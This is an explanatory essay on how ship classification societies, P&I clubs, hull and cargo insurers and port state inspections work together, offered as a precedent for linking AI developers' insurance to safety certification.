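# Ship classification societies and P&amp;I clubs as a precedent for tying AI developers' insurance to safety certification

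## How ships are inspected, certified and insured

A classification society is a private body that sets technical rules for ships, surveys them and certifies that they comply. While a ship holds the certificate, it is "in class". Insurers, charterers and governments rely on class so that they don't have to send their own engineers to inspect every ship they deal with. But the shipowner chooses the society and pays for the surveys. This arrangement took shape in the nineteenth century, so there is a long record to draw on when judging proposals to make an AI developer's insurance depend on a private safety certificate.

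More than 50 organisations offer some form of ship classification, according to *Classification societies* (2022), an information paper from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS). IACS members class over 90 per cent of the tonnage in international trade.

### The parties around one tanker

An oil tanker sailing from the Persian Gulf to Rotterdam often belongs to a company with no other ship. The owner usually hires a manager to find the crew, plan the maintenance and run the ship from day to day. The owner also registers the ship in a flag state, the country legally responsible for the ship's safety certificates. A charterer, perhaps an oil company, hires the ship to carry the crude.

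Three insurers carry different parts of the risk. The hull insurer pays for damage to the ship itself, and the cargo insurer covers the crude for its owner. The protection and indemnity (P&I) club, a mutual insurer that shipowners own together, covers what the tanker's owner may owe other people, such as the cost of cleaning a beach, compensation for an injured seaman or repairs to a pier. At Rotterdam, Dutch inspectors may also board any foreign ship that calls there and detain it if they find it dangerous, a power known as port state control.

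| Party | Who appoints it | Who pays it | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Nobody | The charterer, through hire or freight | To repair the ship, or to stay with a given society, flag or insurer |
| Manager | The owner | The owner | To go on managing the ship |
| Flag state | The owner, by registering there | The owner, through fees and taxes | Registration and safety certificates |
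| Classification society | The shipyard or the owner | The shipyard during building, then the owner | Class |
| Hull insurer | The owner | The owner, through premiums | Cover |
| P&I club | The owner, by joining | The owner and the other members | Membership, and claims outside its rules |
| Cargo insurer | The cargo's owner | The cargo's owner | Cover for cargo in that ship |
| Charterer | Nobody | Its own customers | To hire the ship |
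| Port state | Nobody | Mostly the public purse | Permission to leave port |

The shipowner appoints and pays five of the nine parties. Two of them, the hull insurer and the P&I club, lose money if the ship sinks, but the classification society normally keeps its fee.

Cargo insurers have money at risk but no contract with the classification society or the shipowner's other advisers. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, says they have the least control over a society's neglect. Their customers, the cargo owners, may not look at a ship's class certificate. De Bruyne explains in *Tort Law and the Regulation of Classification Societies* that cargo owners have little need to check each ship's class, because a ship without class would probably not be in service.

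### From the underwriters' book to the owner's certificate

Classification began as a service to insurers. In the eighteenth century, London's ship insurers, known as underwriters, did much of their business at Lloyd's coffee house. To price a voyage, an underwriter had to inspect the ship himself or trust second-hand reports. The University of Oxford's *The "A1" Reputation of the Lloyd's Register of Shipping* recounts that a society formed at the coffee house in 1760 to collect this information in one place, and published its first Register Book in 1764. The book graded each hull with a letter, from A down to U, and in time each ship's equipment with a number, which gave rise to the expression "A1".

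Subscribers paid for the book and faced penalties if they showed their copy to an outsider, while builders paid nothing to have a ship listed. The committee consisted almost entirely of underwriters, and shipowners came to resent it. Relations broke down in 1797, when the society decided that a ship built in London could stay in the first class for thirteen years but an identical ship from another British port could stay for only eight. Two years later a group of merchants, shipowners and underwriters brought out a rival register, which became known as the shipowners' book.

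Royal Museums Greenwich's *Lloyd's Register Of Shipping* records that neither the underwriters' book nor the shipowners' book won enough subscribers. By 1833 they had 163 and 75 respectively. In 1829 the underwriters had admitted losing an average of £500 a year over two decades. According to the University of Oxford study, competition had made classification less accurate, and readers had come to suspect that both registers graded ships for political reasons.

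The two merged in 1834 as Lloyd's Register of British and Foreign Shipping, under a committee of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners. The new society based its grades on surveys. *The Lloyd's Register Archive* (Wilcox, Phillipson and colleagues, 2025) points out, however, that it never wholly gave up the older principle that a ship's class depends on its age. Funding also changed in 1834, with most of the society's income now coming from survey fees charged to shipowners.

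That is largely because surveyors' pay alone would have used up most or all of the income from the register. The 1834 register had 721 subscribers, most of whom would have paid the ordinary rate of three guineas, and the four main London marine insurance companies agreed to pay 100 guineas each. That comes to roughly £2,700 a year. The society's thirteen surveyors in the ports earned between £150 and £200 each and its principal surveyor earned £500, for a total of between £2,450 and £3,100. In 1826 a joint committee of underwriters and owners had wanted a much larger scheme, with 34 surveyors at a cost of £13,700 a year, which sales of the register could not plausibly have covered, and the government had declined to support it.

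A register is also hard to charge for, because a whole office can share one copy. A survey fee is easier to collect, because an owner who wants a ship classed cannot use another ship's classification.

It is hard to establish how the Register's founders argued over who should pay for classification. Much of the story comes from Frederick Martin's 1876 history of Lloyd's, and Wright and Fayle warn in *A History of Lloyd's* (1928) that Martin is not always reliable, even in direct quotation. Wilcox and colleagues report that the minutes of the Register's finance committee, which might have settled the question, no longer exist. But shipowners were clearly paying by the 1880s, when a ship could lose its class over unpaid fees, and they still pay for classification today.

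The reformed society knew that people would question its surveyors' independence, so it paid surveyors three or four times what a skilled city worker earned and barred them from investing in any ship they inspected. Surveyors reported on each ship, and a committee in London decided its class. From 1840, another committee toured the ports to check the surveyors' work. Owners and builders still disputed grades, which was the main reason the general committee ruled on seven individual ships at one meeting in November 1866.

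Historians disagree about how often surveyors moved between ports. According to the University of Oxford study, they moved frequently so that they would not grow too close to local shipbuilders. Jones (2023), in *Local knowledge, global change*, found from the society's staff books that the vast majority of the first generation spent their whole surveying careers in the port where they started. Many were already local men. John Brunton, a surveyor at Sunderland, was a Sunderland shipbuilder who had come close to bankruptcy the year before his appointment. John Oakshott at Portsmouth continued to trade as a coal merchant while surveying, which required the committee's written consent. Because Jones's evidence comes directly from employment records, the rotation policy seems to have been seldom carried out, at least in the 1830s.

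In 1878 the owners of a steamer sued the Register for suspending their ship's class, and lost. The judge held that "the chief duty of the Association is not to shipowners" but to the public who use ships in reliance on the classification. From then on, the legal position in England was that a society's main duty was to the public, even though shipowners paid for its services.

Classification societies developed similarly in other countries. Bureau Veritas' *Our History* traces the society to an information office for marine insurers that opened in Antwerp in 1828. Societies in Italy, the United States, Norway, Germany and Japan followed before the end of the century. These national societies needed common standards once ships from different countries used the same ports. A 1930 international convention on load lines, the marks that show how deeply a ship may be loaded, recommended that the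 societies work together. Seven of them founded the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) in 1968.

The P&I clubs began separately from the classification societies. By the 1840s the underwriters at Lloyd's were competing hard to insure hulls, but they would not cover shipowners' growing liabilities to third parties. The Shipowners' Club's *Our history* highlights two Acts of Parliament that added to these liabilities. An 1846 Act let the dependants of people killed through improper navigation sue the shipowner, and an 1847 Act let harbour authorities recover the cost of damage to their property. Owners responded by insuring one another, and the first club to do this opened in 1855. Shipowners still control this liability insurance, and they now also pay for the certificates that insurers introduced.

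### How a ship gets class and keeps it

Before construction begins, the classification society's engineers check the ship's plans against its rules. Its surveyors then visit the shipyard during construction, visit the factories that supply the steel, engines and castings, and join the sea trials. If the ship meets the rules, the society issues a certificate of class. Societies have mostly stopped grading ships, so a modern ship is either in class or not.

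A classification society's rules cover the strength of the hull and the reliability of the machinery that propels, steers and powers the ship. They generally don't cover the number and qualifications of the crew, the lifeboats or how the ship handles. A certificate of class attests that the ship complies with the society's rules. IACS stresses that it is not a warranty of safety or seaworthiness, and the society has no control over the ship's operation or maintenance between surveys.

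After delivery the ship enters a five-year cycle of surveys. Each year a surveyor makes an annual survey, a general inspection of the hull, equipment and machinery that takes from a few hours to a few days. An intermediate survey around the middle of the cycle goes further and, for older ships of some types, includes a dry-docking. The cycle ends with the special survey, which is the basis for renewing the ship's class and can take several weeks, usually with the ship out of the water. Surveyors must also examine the outside of the hull twice in the five years, no more than 36 months apart.

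The timing of a ship's annual survey is flexible. If the anniversary date on its certificate is 15 April, the survey can take place at any time from 16 January to 15 July.

Even with these surveys, most of the ship goes unseen most of the time. A class surveyor may go aboard only once in twelve months, and IACS accepts that the surveyor cannot scrutinise the entire structure on that visit. Surveyors inspect a sample, concentrating on the places where they expect corrosion, high stress or fatigue, based on experience and the ship's age. For the rest they depend on the owner, who has a duty to report damage and defects, so much of the system fails if the owner hides a crack between surveys.

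Surveyors inspect tankers and bulk carriers more closely under the Enhanced Survey Programme, which IACS and governments tightened again after 1999. They must get within arm's reach of selected parts of the tank structure, and they require more measurements of the steel as the ship ages. Once such a ship is fifteen years old, its mid-cycle bottom inspection must take place in dry dock, although divers may be able to do it on a younger ship.

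Measuring the thickness of the steel is the most objective part of a survey. A technician presses a probe against one face of a plate, and the instrument times an ultrasonic pulse to the far face and back. Sound moves through steel at about 5,900 metres a second, so if the echo returns after four millionths of a second, the plate is just under 12 millimetres thick. The surveyor then compares the reading with the original thickness and the loss the rules allow.

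Suppose a hull plate was 16 millimetres thick when the ship was new and now measures 12, a loss of a quarter. Whether it passes depends on how much loss is allowed, which varies with the classification society, the ship and the part of the hull.

If the limit is 20 per cent, a plate that was originally 16 millimetres thick may lose 3.2 millimetres. If it is thinner than 12.8 millimetres, it fails and the owner has to replace it.

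If the limit is 30 per cent, the plate may lose 4.8 millimetres, so at 12 millimetres thick it is still acceptable but has used up 83 per cent of its margin. IACS's survey requirements for tankers define wastage beyond 75 per cent of the margin as "substantial corrosion", and surveyors must measure such areas again at later annual surveys because the plate could reach its limit before the next special survey. If it took twenty years to lose 4 millimetres, it will lose the remaining 0.8 in four more at the same rate, a year before that survey is due.

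A surveyor who finds a defect that affects class can require an immediate repair or impose a condition of class, which requires a repair or check by a set date if the ship is to keep its class. Older documents misleadingly call this a "recommendation". Societies also keep "memoranda" on a ship's file. Many are harmless notes about matters such as small dents, but IACS concedes that some have the practical effect of conditions of class. Anyone assessing a ship's condition therefore needs its file as well as its certificate.

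A ship whose owner neglects these requirements can lose its class in two stages, suspension and then withdrawal. Suspension is automatic if the special survey is overdue, or if the window for an annual or intermediate survey closes before the survey is done. The society can also choose to suspend class, for example when a condition of class is not met by its due date and no postponement has been agreed, when the owner conceals damage, or when the ship sails overloaded. If the suspension lasts more than six months, the society withdraws class. It also withdraws class at the owner's request.

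When a classification society suspends a ship's class, it tells the owner and the flag state, publishes the suspension on its website and reports it to Equasis, a public database of ships. It informs underwriters directly only if they have asked. These notices can be delayed because societies record due dates but do not systematically monitor all of them, so a ship may qualify for suspension before anyone at the society notices. The delay is a risk for insurers whose policies depend on class.

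### Class for the owner, certificates for the flag state

A ship in class also needs statutory certificates, which prove that it meets minimum standards of construction, equipment and operation. International treaties, chiefly the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), oblige each flag state to make sure that its ships meet these standards. Most flag states lack the engineers and the offices in foreign ports to do all the surveys themselves. The treaties let them delegate the work to a recognised organisation, usually a classification society.

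By 1890, Britain's Parliament had written into law a rule that Lloyd's Register already applied to the ships it classed, which required a minimum height of deck above the waterline when a ship was loaded. Parliament also authorised the Register and two other bodies to survey ships for compliance. Today the British government's list, *UK Authorised Recognised Organisations (ROs)*, names six societies, including Lloyd's Register, Bureau Veritas and the American Bureau of Shipping. All six must meet a code for such organisations set by the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping.

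De Bruyne distinguishes a classification society's two functions by the source of its authority. Classification is a private contract, voluntary in principle, in which the society applies its own rules for an owner or shipyard and answers to that customer. Statutory certification is compulsory. The society carries it out for the flag state under public rules, answers to that government, and can usually demand repairs or invalidate a certificate on its behalf.

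On board, class and statutory surveys are hard to tell apart. SOLAS requires a ship to meet the structural, mechanical and electrical rules of a recognised society, or equally safe national standards, so the societies' private rules are already part of the public ones. A surveyor who has checked the hull for class has also done most of the work for the statutory construction and load line certificates. Sending a second surveyor would cost the owner more and give the flag state little new information, so the class survey also counts as the statutory survey if the flag state has authorised the society. IACS members also generally decline statutory work on ships they do not class, except for safety management and security certificates.

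IACS describes classification societies as independent, with no commercial interest in owning, building, operating or insuring ships, and makes this a condition of membership. This is a fair account of their ownership and control, but it does not cover fees. When a flag state delegates its surveys to a society, the society's customer is the owner of the ship being inspected, who can switch to another society.

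When a society suspends or withdraws a ship's class, the flag state generally cancels the ship's construction and equipment certificates, and the ship can no longer trade legally. Because the society inspects for both the owner and the government, moving a ship to a different society usually changes the inspector for both.

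## How insurers use the class certificate

An owner whose ship loses class can also lose the ship's insurance. Hull insurers and P&I clubs require class in their contracts, and so do some cargo insurers.

### What the P&I clubs require

The International Group is an association of twelve P&I clubs that together insure about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage (Intelligent Insurer, *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27*, 2025). The clubs share large claims and jointly buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers). Because each club helps pay for accidents involving the others' ships, they have adopted common rules on class.

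The current version of these rules appears in London P&I Club's *Class 5 The Protecting and Indemnity (P&I) Rules & Clauses 2026/2027*, where "Class 5" refers to a division of the club, not to ship classification. Under Rule 8, the owner must keep the ship fully classed with a society the club approves for as long as the club insures it. The owner must promptly tell the society about any damage that might lead it to order repairs, and must meet all the society's requirements by the dates it sets. The club can see the society's records on the ship, and the owner must give the club 30 days' notice before changing society.

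An owner who breaks any of these rules can lose all cover for the period of the breach, even for accidents the breach did not cause, unless a committee of members decides otherwise. Suppose a society orders an owner to repair a corroded tank by 1 March, and on 10 March, with the tank still unrepaired, a falling crate injures a docker. On the wording of the rule, the club owes the owner nothing for the docker's claim, which could far exceed the cost of the repair.

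The rule does not list the approved societies. In 2006 the clubs told a working group of the IOPC Funds, the intergovernmental bodies that compensate victims of tanker spills, that they did not insist that a ship be classed by a member of IACS. But very few of their ships were classed elsewhere, according to the IOPC Funds' *Report on the First Meeting of the Fourth Intersessional Working Group* (2006).

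### Hull and cargo policies

Under London's standard clauses of 2003, a ship's hull insurance ends if the ship loses its class, or if the owner misses a deadline the classification society has set on a matter of seaworthiness. A ship at sea stays covered until it reaches the next port. These terms appear in *La suppression de l'assurance de la navigation sous-normes* (Coghlin, 2004), a report for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). London hull clauses also end the cover if the owner changes society without the insurers' agreement. Banks that lend against ships require hull insurance, so losing class can also put the owner's loan at risk.

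Cargo insurers have a harder task, because their customer owns the goods and often doesn't choose the ship. A trading company usually buys one "open" policy to cover everything it will ship in a year. The insurer may add the Institute Classification Clause, which requires the carrying ships to be classed with an IACS member and below a certain age. If the goods travel on a ship that doesn't meet these requirements, the insurer can charge an extra premium.

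Under this clause, a ship's class does affect the price, but insurers often fail to enforce the clause. Checking which ships carried the goods takes a lot of costly paperwork, and the goods may have gone on the first ship available. Coghlin reports that insurers sometimes respond to competition by leaving the clause out, or by covering goods on an excluded ship at no extra charge. The largest companies' policies very rarely contain the clause.

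### Class decides whether a ship gets cover, but rarely the price

P&I and hull insurers decide whether to accept a ship before they discuss the premium. According to Coghlin, underwriters keep the two decisions strictly separate and will not insure a ship at any premium if they judge it or its operator to be substandard.

At the first stage, underwriters check that the ship is classed by a classification society they trust. They also look at the ship's flag, its usual charterers, the crew's origin and any frequent changes of society or manager. Some insurers accept only societies that are IACS members.

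A club's underwriter bases the premium on what fleets with similar ship types, cargoes, ages and flags have cost the club, then adjusts it for the owner's own claims. Clubs charge by the gross ton, a measure of a ship's internal volume, so the bill also depends on size. After some years the owner's claims record outweighs almost everything else, and underwriters say that most fleets "set their own premium". Owners of well-run and badly run ships may therefore pay much the same if their claims are similar. A very competent crew can even come with a higher premium if it is from a high-wage country, because its injury claims are larger.

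This list of pricing factors does not include the choice among approved societies, so in 2004 that choice probably made little or no difference to the premium. Some clubs, however, were already developing formulas that gave more weight to signs of quality. London P&I Club's current rules also let it change an owner's premium after a material change in the risk, which could include a move to a weaker society, but neither measure amounts to a discount for choosing a strict one.

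The Group's reinsurance charges, which owners pay as part of their premium, don't depend on class either. UK P&I Club's *Circular 22/25* (2025) lists the rates for the 2026/27 insurance year, which vary only by type of ship. A crude oil tanker of 100,000 gross tons pays 57.58 cents a ton, or $57,580 for the year, whichever approved society classes it.

Modern class also gives underwriters little help in setting premiums, because a ship either has the certificate or lacks it. A register that graded hulls from A to U could support a scale of premiums. Coghlin suggested that societies could offer at least one clearly defined higher grade.

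Once the club has approved a more lenient society, an owner therefore has no obvious way to save on insurance by choosing a stricter one. The insurance contract gives the owner a strong reason to stay in class, but very little to seek out a demanding surveyor.

### The clubs' own surveys

Clubs began sending their own surveyors to ships around 1990. According to Carden (2006), in *The role of P&I Clubs in raising shipping standards*, they did so because they had come to doubt the reliability of class surveys and because the societies did not assess how well a crew ran the ship, which matters greatly to a liability insurer. Hull insurers had similar doubts in the early 1990s, and some demanded structural surveys by an outside body, the Salvage Association. By 2004 they had stopped, as their confidence in the larger societies slowly returned.

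For years each club decided for itself which ships to survey. One might inspect ten-year-old ships on entry and another only those over fifteen. By 2006 the Group had agreed on minimum requirements:

- Clubs survey any seagoing ship aged twelve or more when its owner applies to join.
- They survey tankers aged ten or more that carried heavy fuel oil as cargo in the previous year.
- They include any ship on the European Commission's blacklist.

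A club may also survey a ship that moves from an IACS society to one outside IACS, or whose claims record is worsening. According to West P&I's *Condition surveys*, the heavy fuel oil survey is still a Group requirement. The same page has a separate form for ultrasonic tests of whether cargo hatches are watertight.

If the surveyor finds defects, the owner must correct them within the time the club allows. The London P&I Club can end the insurance at once after a bad survey, or refuse to pay for accidents that the defects help to cause. Under its rules, an inspection is not an approval or warranty of the ship, so an owner who passes one cannot later cite it against the club.

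The clubs told the IOPC Funds working group that these surveys covered only 10 to 20 per cent of their ships. They also shared little of what they found with each other. The Group's central database recorded a ship's name, its identification number and the date of the survey, but not the result, so another club had to ask the owner for the report. Privacy law was one obstacle. In Norway at the time, it was a crime for an insurer to pass on information about a customer without permission.

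### The OECD's proposals and the clubs' reply

The OECD's Maritime Transport Committee suspected that insurance was keeping substandard ships in business. *Marine insurers should refuse to pay says OECD* describes an earlier policy statement in which the committee urged insurers not to pay owners' fines for safety and pollution offences and asked member countries to back a licensing system for classification societies. The committee then commissioned Terence Coghlin, a former chairman of the International Group, to find out whether insurers could withdraw cover from substandard ships without harming the victims of accidents.

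Coghlin expected little from hull insurers. Capital was plentiful and competition was fierce, so almost any owner could find cover somewhere. He had more hope for the P&I clubs, whose members compete for cargo with substandard operators and help to pay those operators' claims.

He also thought higher premiums would do little to deter substandard operators. Hull and P&I insurance each made up about 5 per cent of a ship's running costs, so doubling the P&I premium would raise those costs by only about 5 per cent, which all but the most marginal operators could easily afford. He thought insurers had to identify substandard operators and refuse to cover them.

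Coghlin proposed that each club bear more of its own claims, to push clubs to choose more carefully. In 2004 a club paid the first $5 million of a claim, its retention, before the other clubs contributed. He suggested raising this to $10 million or forbidding clubs to reinsure it. He also asked whether insurers should pay for class surveys instead of owners, which would have partly reversed the change of 1834.

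The clubs had adopted several new measures by 2006, including the common survey rules and the database. They also planned to penalise any club that insured a very bad ship. Carden, deputy chairman of the club managers Thomas Miller P&I, described a plan under which a club could ask a panel of experts to "designate" such a ship. The club insuring it would then bear the first $12 million of any claim instead of the usual $6 million. The Group first wanted legal advice on whether this would abuse its dominant position, since its clubs covered about 95 per cent of the world's tankers.

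The clubs disagreed with critics who said that substandard ships caused more damage and that good owners subsidised bad ones. Carden argued that no statistics showed either. Coghlin had found some support for Carden's view. Owners who split their fleets between two clubs reported that differences in cost came almost entirely from their own claims. Pilots' errors, which can happen on any ship, caused as many large claims as mechanical failures.

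But this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Comparing the claims of good and bad operators requires knowing which operators are bad, and Coghlin concedes that many remain unidentified because they have had no large claim. A few large claims also dominate the figures. In one club's analysis, claims above $100,000 made up less than 2 per cent of the number but almost 72 per cent of the cost. With so few large claims, a real difference in risk could easily go unnoticed. Both men had also spent years in the clubs' business. The data leave the question open, and a club that prices on past claims cannot charge a careless owner more if he has not yet had any.

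### One large claim, layer by layer

A mutual club has no outside shareholders to absorb its losses. Each year the board estimates what the club needs and collects it from the members in payments known as calls. If claims turn out worse than expected, the board can demand a supplementary call. An owner who leaves can pay a "release call" to be free of later demands. West P&I's *No. 12 2025/26 Class 1 (P&I) and Class 2 (FD&D)* sets the release call at 15 per cent of the estimated total call for recent years.

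Suppose a container ship destroys a bridge in 2026/27 and its owner is liable for $900 million. Apart from the owner's deductible, the layers in UK P&I Club's circular would divide the bill as follows.

| Part of the claim | Who pays | Share of the $900 million |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | The ship's own club | $10 million |
| $10 million to $100 million | All the Group's clubs, through the pool | $90 million |
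| $100 million to $750 million | First layer of reinsurance | $650 million |
| $750 million to $1.5 billion | Second layer of reinsurance | $150 million |
| $1.5 billion to $2.35 billion | Third layer of reinsurance | Nothing |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | "Overspill" reinsurance | Nothing |

The clubs bear more of this than the table shows, because Hydra, a Bermuda reinsurer that the Group owns, pays the first $103.6 million of the year's losses in the first layer before the outside market pays. Cover for an oil spill would stop at $1 billion, the limit for pollution claims in Skuld's *Renewal Update II* (2025).

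Very little of the $900 million would count against the shipowner responsible, because clubs leave most of a very large claim out of the owner's record. They consider such accidents largely a matter of luck. The insurance broker Lockton lists one formula for 2025/26 that counts the first $2.5 million of a claim and a tenth of the rest up to $10 million. Under that formula, $3.25 million would count against this owner, less than 0.5% of the damage. Clubs have traditionally aimed to recover such a sum over about eight years, which would add roughly $400,000 a year to the owner's premium.

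Other owners pay most of the rest through their calls and reinsurance charges. West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2025/26* (2024) reports that the Group's overall reinsurance premium rose after a container ship brought down a bridge in Baltimore in 2024. Owners who had never caused such damage also paid the increase. For 2026/27, the rate for container ships rose by another 15 per cent, while the rates for crude oil tankers, dry cargo ships and passenger ships fell.

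### Does sharing claims make clubs more careful?

In *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners*, Afroze (2026) uses P&I clubs as a model for insuring AI systems and argues that they avoid moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. All members pay when one has a large loss, so they all have a reason to invest in prevention.

But sharing claims can also weaken the incentive to be careful, because the careless owner pays only a small part, and so does the club that accepted him. Coghlin thought the pool reduced the penalty for poor selection unacceptably, especially as many clubs also reinsured their own retention. Under the 2026/27 figures, if twelve clubs shared the pool equally, a club that brought in a $100 million claim would pay its own $10 million plus $7.5 million of the pooled $90 million. The other clubs would pay $82.5 million. Doubling the retention for a designated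 ship would raise the first club's total to about $27 million.

The retention has reached the $10 million that Coghlin proposed, although inflation since 2004 has offset some of the increase. Clubs that bring more than their share of claims to the pool also end up paying more, but only gradually.

To police one another, members would also need to know who is careless, but they don't see each other's survey reports, so the job falls to the club's managers. Managers want a larger club because it spreads risk better, but they also worry about its reputation, since the shipping press reports which fleets join and leave. Carden writes that an underwriter often turns down more tonnage than he accepts. Clubs are less likely to expel a fleet they have already accepted. Coghlin found that a large club might drop two or three fleets a year, and that these fleets easily found another insurer.

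The Group normally requires an owner who moves between member clubs to pay the old club's rate for the first year, so he cannot escape a bad claims record by switching. Even so, pooling seems to weaken the financial incentive to take care at the level where accidents do the most harm. Any discipline comes mainly from the clubs' rules and surveys.

### When the law requires insurance

If a club can refuse to pay because a ship was out of class, accident victims such as a fishing village with oil on its beach may get nothing from an owner with no other assets. The London P&I Club also requires owners to pay a claim before the club reimburses them, a rule it has invoked against Spain over the tanker *Prestige*.

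Governments dealt with this first for oil tankers. Under the Civil Liability Convention of 1969 and its 1992 protocol, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil, such as crude or heavy fuel oil, must have insurance and a state certificate proving it. The club sends the state a confirmation called a "blue card", and the state issues the certificate. Victims can then claim directly from the club, up to the treaty's limit. The club can use the defences the treaty gives the owner, such as an act of war, and can also refuse to pay if the owner caused the damage by wilful misconduct. As long as the state certificate remains valid, the club cannot refuse on the grounds that the ship had lost its class, or even that the club had withdrawn the owner's cover.

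Later treaties apply the same approach to other kinds of harm. The Bunkers Convention, in force since 2008, covers spills of ships' own fuel. Similar rules took effect for passengers in 2014 and for wreck removal in 2015. A 2009 European Union directive requires ships of 300 gross tons or more that use EU ports to have insurance for maritime claims in general, up to the limits of an international convention. A port state can expel a ship that has no certificate of insurance.

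Insurers can refuse to take part if the liability is too large. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 set very high limits on owners' liability and let individual states impose unlimited liability. The clubs refused to issue the guarantees the law required because they feared direct claims on that scale would threaten their cover for everyone else. Owners had to buy costly new financial products from other providers to keep trading with the United States.

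None of these laws makes class a condition of the insurance. They require an insurer that can pay, and governments decide which insurers to accept. Coghlin wanted a small international committee to approve only insurers that were financially sound and strict about the owners they covered. Without such a test, an owner whom the Group's clubs reject can still satisfy the law with a less demanding insurer that a government will accept.

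## How port states use the class certificate

Port states use class mainly to decide which ships to inspect first and how often, while insurers use it to decide whether to cover a ship.

### Why ports inspect ships that already have certificates

A ship's owner chooses the flag state and classification society that certify it. The port state has no say in either choice and would suffer the spill if the ship broke up off its coast. This separation from the owner makes port inspections more credible, according to *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010).

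Marine Link's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that European port authorities are finding more ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates. Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* reports that authorities in Asia have found genuine certificates with validity periods extended beyond treaty limits.

Eight North Sea states began coordinating their inspections in 1978 under an agreement that the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) replaced in 1982. Paris MoU's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* lists 27 maritime authorities, covering Canada and most of coastal Europe, with Russia suspended. The Tokyo MOU coordinates inspections in the Asia-Pacific region, and the US Coast Guard runs its own system.

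A port inspector starts by checking the ship's certificates and general condition. A more detailed inspection requires "clear grounds" for believing that the ship breaks the rules. The inspection may take the crew away from loading or discharging cargo. The inspector can test a fire pump or a fire door, but usually can't enter a full cargo tank or see the bottom of the hull, which a class surveyor can examine in dry dock along with the emptied tanks. Port inspectors had boarded the tanker *Erika* in the years before it broke in two in 1999.

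The faults that inspectors record, known as deficiencies, reflect these limits. The most common ones in the Paris region in 2025 were all faults that an inspector can find without entering a cargo tank. They concerned safety management, fire doors, seafarers' employment agreements, engine room cleanliness and electrical installations.

If a deficiency is serious enough, the port state detains the ship until the owner corrects it. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections in 2025. Inspectors found deficiencies in 60 per cent of them and detained the ship in 688 (4.18 per cent, up from 4.03 per cent in 2024). The member states also banned 19 ships from their ports, most often for repeated detentions in recent years.

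### From the target factor to the risk profile

Until 2011, each Paris member aimed to inspect 25 per cent of the individual ships that called at its ports. It chose them with the help of a "target factor", a score that combined the ship's flag, type and age with its inspection history. A ship scored worse if it was new to the region, had not been inspected for six months, had been detained before or had uncorrected deficiencies. According to *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*, a summary from the International Association of Ports and Harbors, the score also took into account whether the European Union recognised the ship's classification society and whether that society's record of deficiencies was worse than average.

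The "ship risk profile" replaced the target factor in January 2011. It also takes account of the record of the company that manages the ship. UK P&I Club's *New Inspection Regime* explains that the members gave up their separate 25 per cent targets at the same time and jointly committed to inspecting every ship that visits the region.

The profile sorts ships into high, standard and low risk. A ship with five or more points is high risk. The table scores a fifteen-year-old oil tanker registered in Togo, first as if classed by Lloyd's Register and then as if classed by the Bulgarian Register of Shipping, assuming that Togo accepts both. Its manager has a medium grade, and port states have detained the ship once in the past three years. The points come from a presentation by UK P&I Club.

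| Criterion | Points available | With Lloyd's Register | With the Bulgarian Register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker, gas carrier, bulk carrier or passenger ship | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| More than 12 years old | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flag on the Paris black list | 1 for medium risk, 2 for anything worse | 1 | 1 |
| Society with a low or very low grade | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Company with a low or very low grade | 2 | 0 | 0 |
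| Two or more detentions in 36 months | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **4 (standard risk)** | **5 (high risk)** |

Under European Union law, a standard-risk ship must have its next periodic inspection after twelve months, and a high-risk ship after six. The change of society therefore roughly doubles how often inspectors board this tanker. It does not make each inspection more thorough, because tankers over twelve years old receive an "expanded" inspection whatever their risk profile, according to a British government notice, *MSN 1832 (M) Amendment 2 The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations* (2025).

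The extra point matters only near the threshold. Under a flag with a good record, the same tanker would score three or four points and stay at standard risk with either society. If its manager had a low grade, it would score six or seven and be high risk with either.

The society matters more for ships at the low-risk end of the scale. To count as low risk, a ship must meet every condition for that category in the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile*. Its society must have a high grade and EU recognition, its flag and company must also have good records, and no inspection in the past 36 months may have found more than five deficiencies. A low-risk ship can go up to 36 months between periodic inspections. If its owner moves it to a society with a medium grade, it becomes standard risk and must be inspected every year.

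This gives the owner of a good ship a reason to care about the society's reputation, which the insurance premium rarely does. But the eight societies whose ships had the most inspections in the Paris MoU region all have a high grade, so an owner choosing among them gains no advantage with port states by picking the strictest.

### How ports grade the societies

Port states grade classification societies on their statutory work as recognised organisations. A detention counts against a society only if the inspector decides that the society was responsible for a deficiency that justified detaining the ship. For example, a detention should count if the society passed a fire pump that was already badly corroded, but not if the crew damaged the pump afterwards.

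The Paris MoU adds up three years of these detentions and compares them with a benchmark of 2 per cent of inspections. Because a small society could do well or badly by luck, the method allows a margin around the benchmark. For *N* inspections, the two limits are:

0.02*N* ± (0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98 × *N*))

A society with more detentions than the upper limit is graded low or worse, one with fewer than the lower limit is graded high, and one in between is graded medium. The Bulgarian Register had 273 inspections, so its benchmark is about 5.5 detentions and its limits are roughly 1 and 10. It had 11 detentions and received a low grade.

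Paris MoU's *Recognized Organization Performance Table 2023-2025* (2026) gives the grades in force until July 2027. It grades eleven societies high, eighteen medium and none very low. The three low entries are the Bulgarian Register, the Hellas Naval Bureau of Shipping and a group labelled "other".

These limits are lenient for large societies. In 2025 the average rate of detentions attributed to a society was 0.43 per cent, far below the 2 per cent benchmark. DNV, the Norwegian society, had 26 detentions attributed to it in 18,350 inspections and could have had more than 300 without losing its high grade.

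Small societies need a lower detention rate to earn a high grade. The Croatian Register of Shipping had one detention in 220 inspections, a rate of 0.45 per cent, and received a medium grade. Japan's Nippon Kaiji Kyokai had a slightly higher rate, 0.47 per cent, but received a high grade because it had 8,908 inspections.

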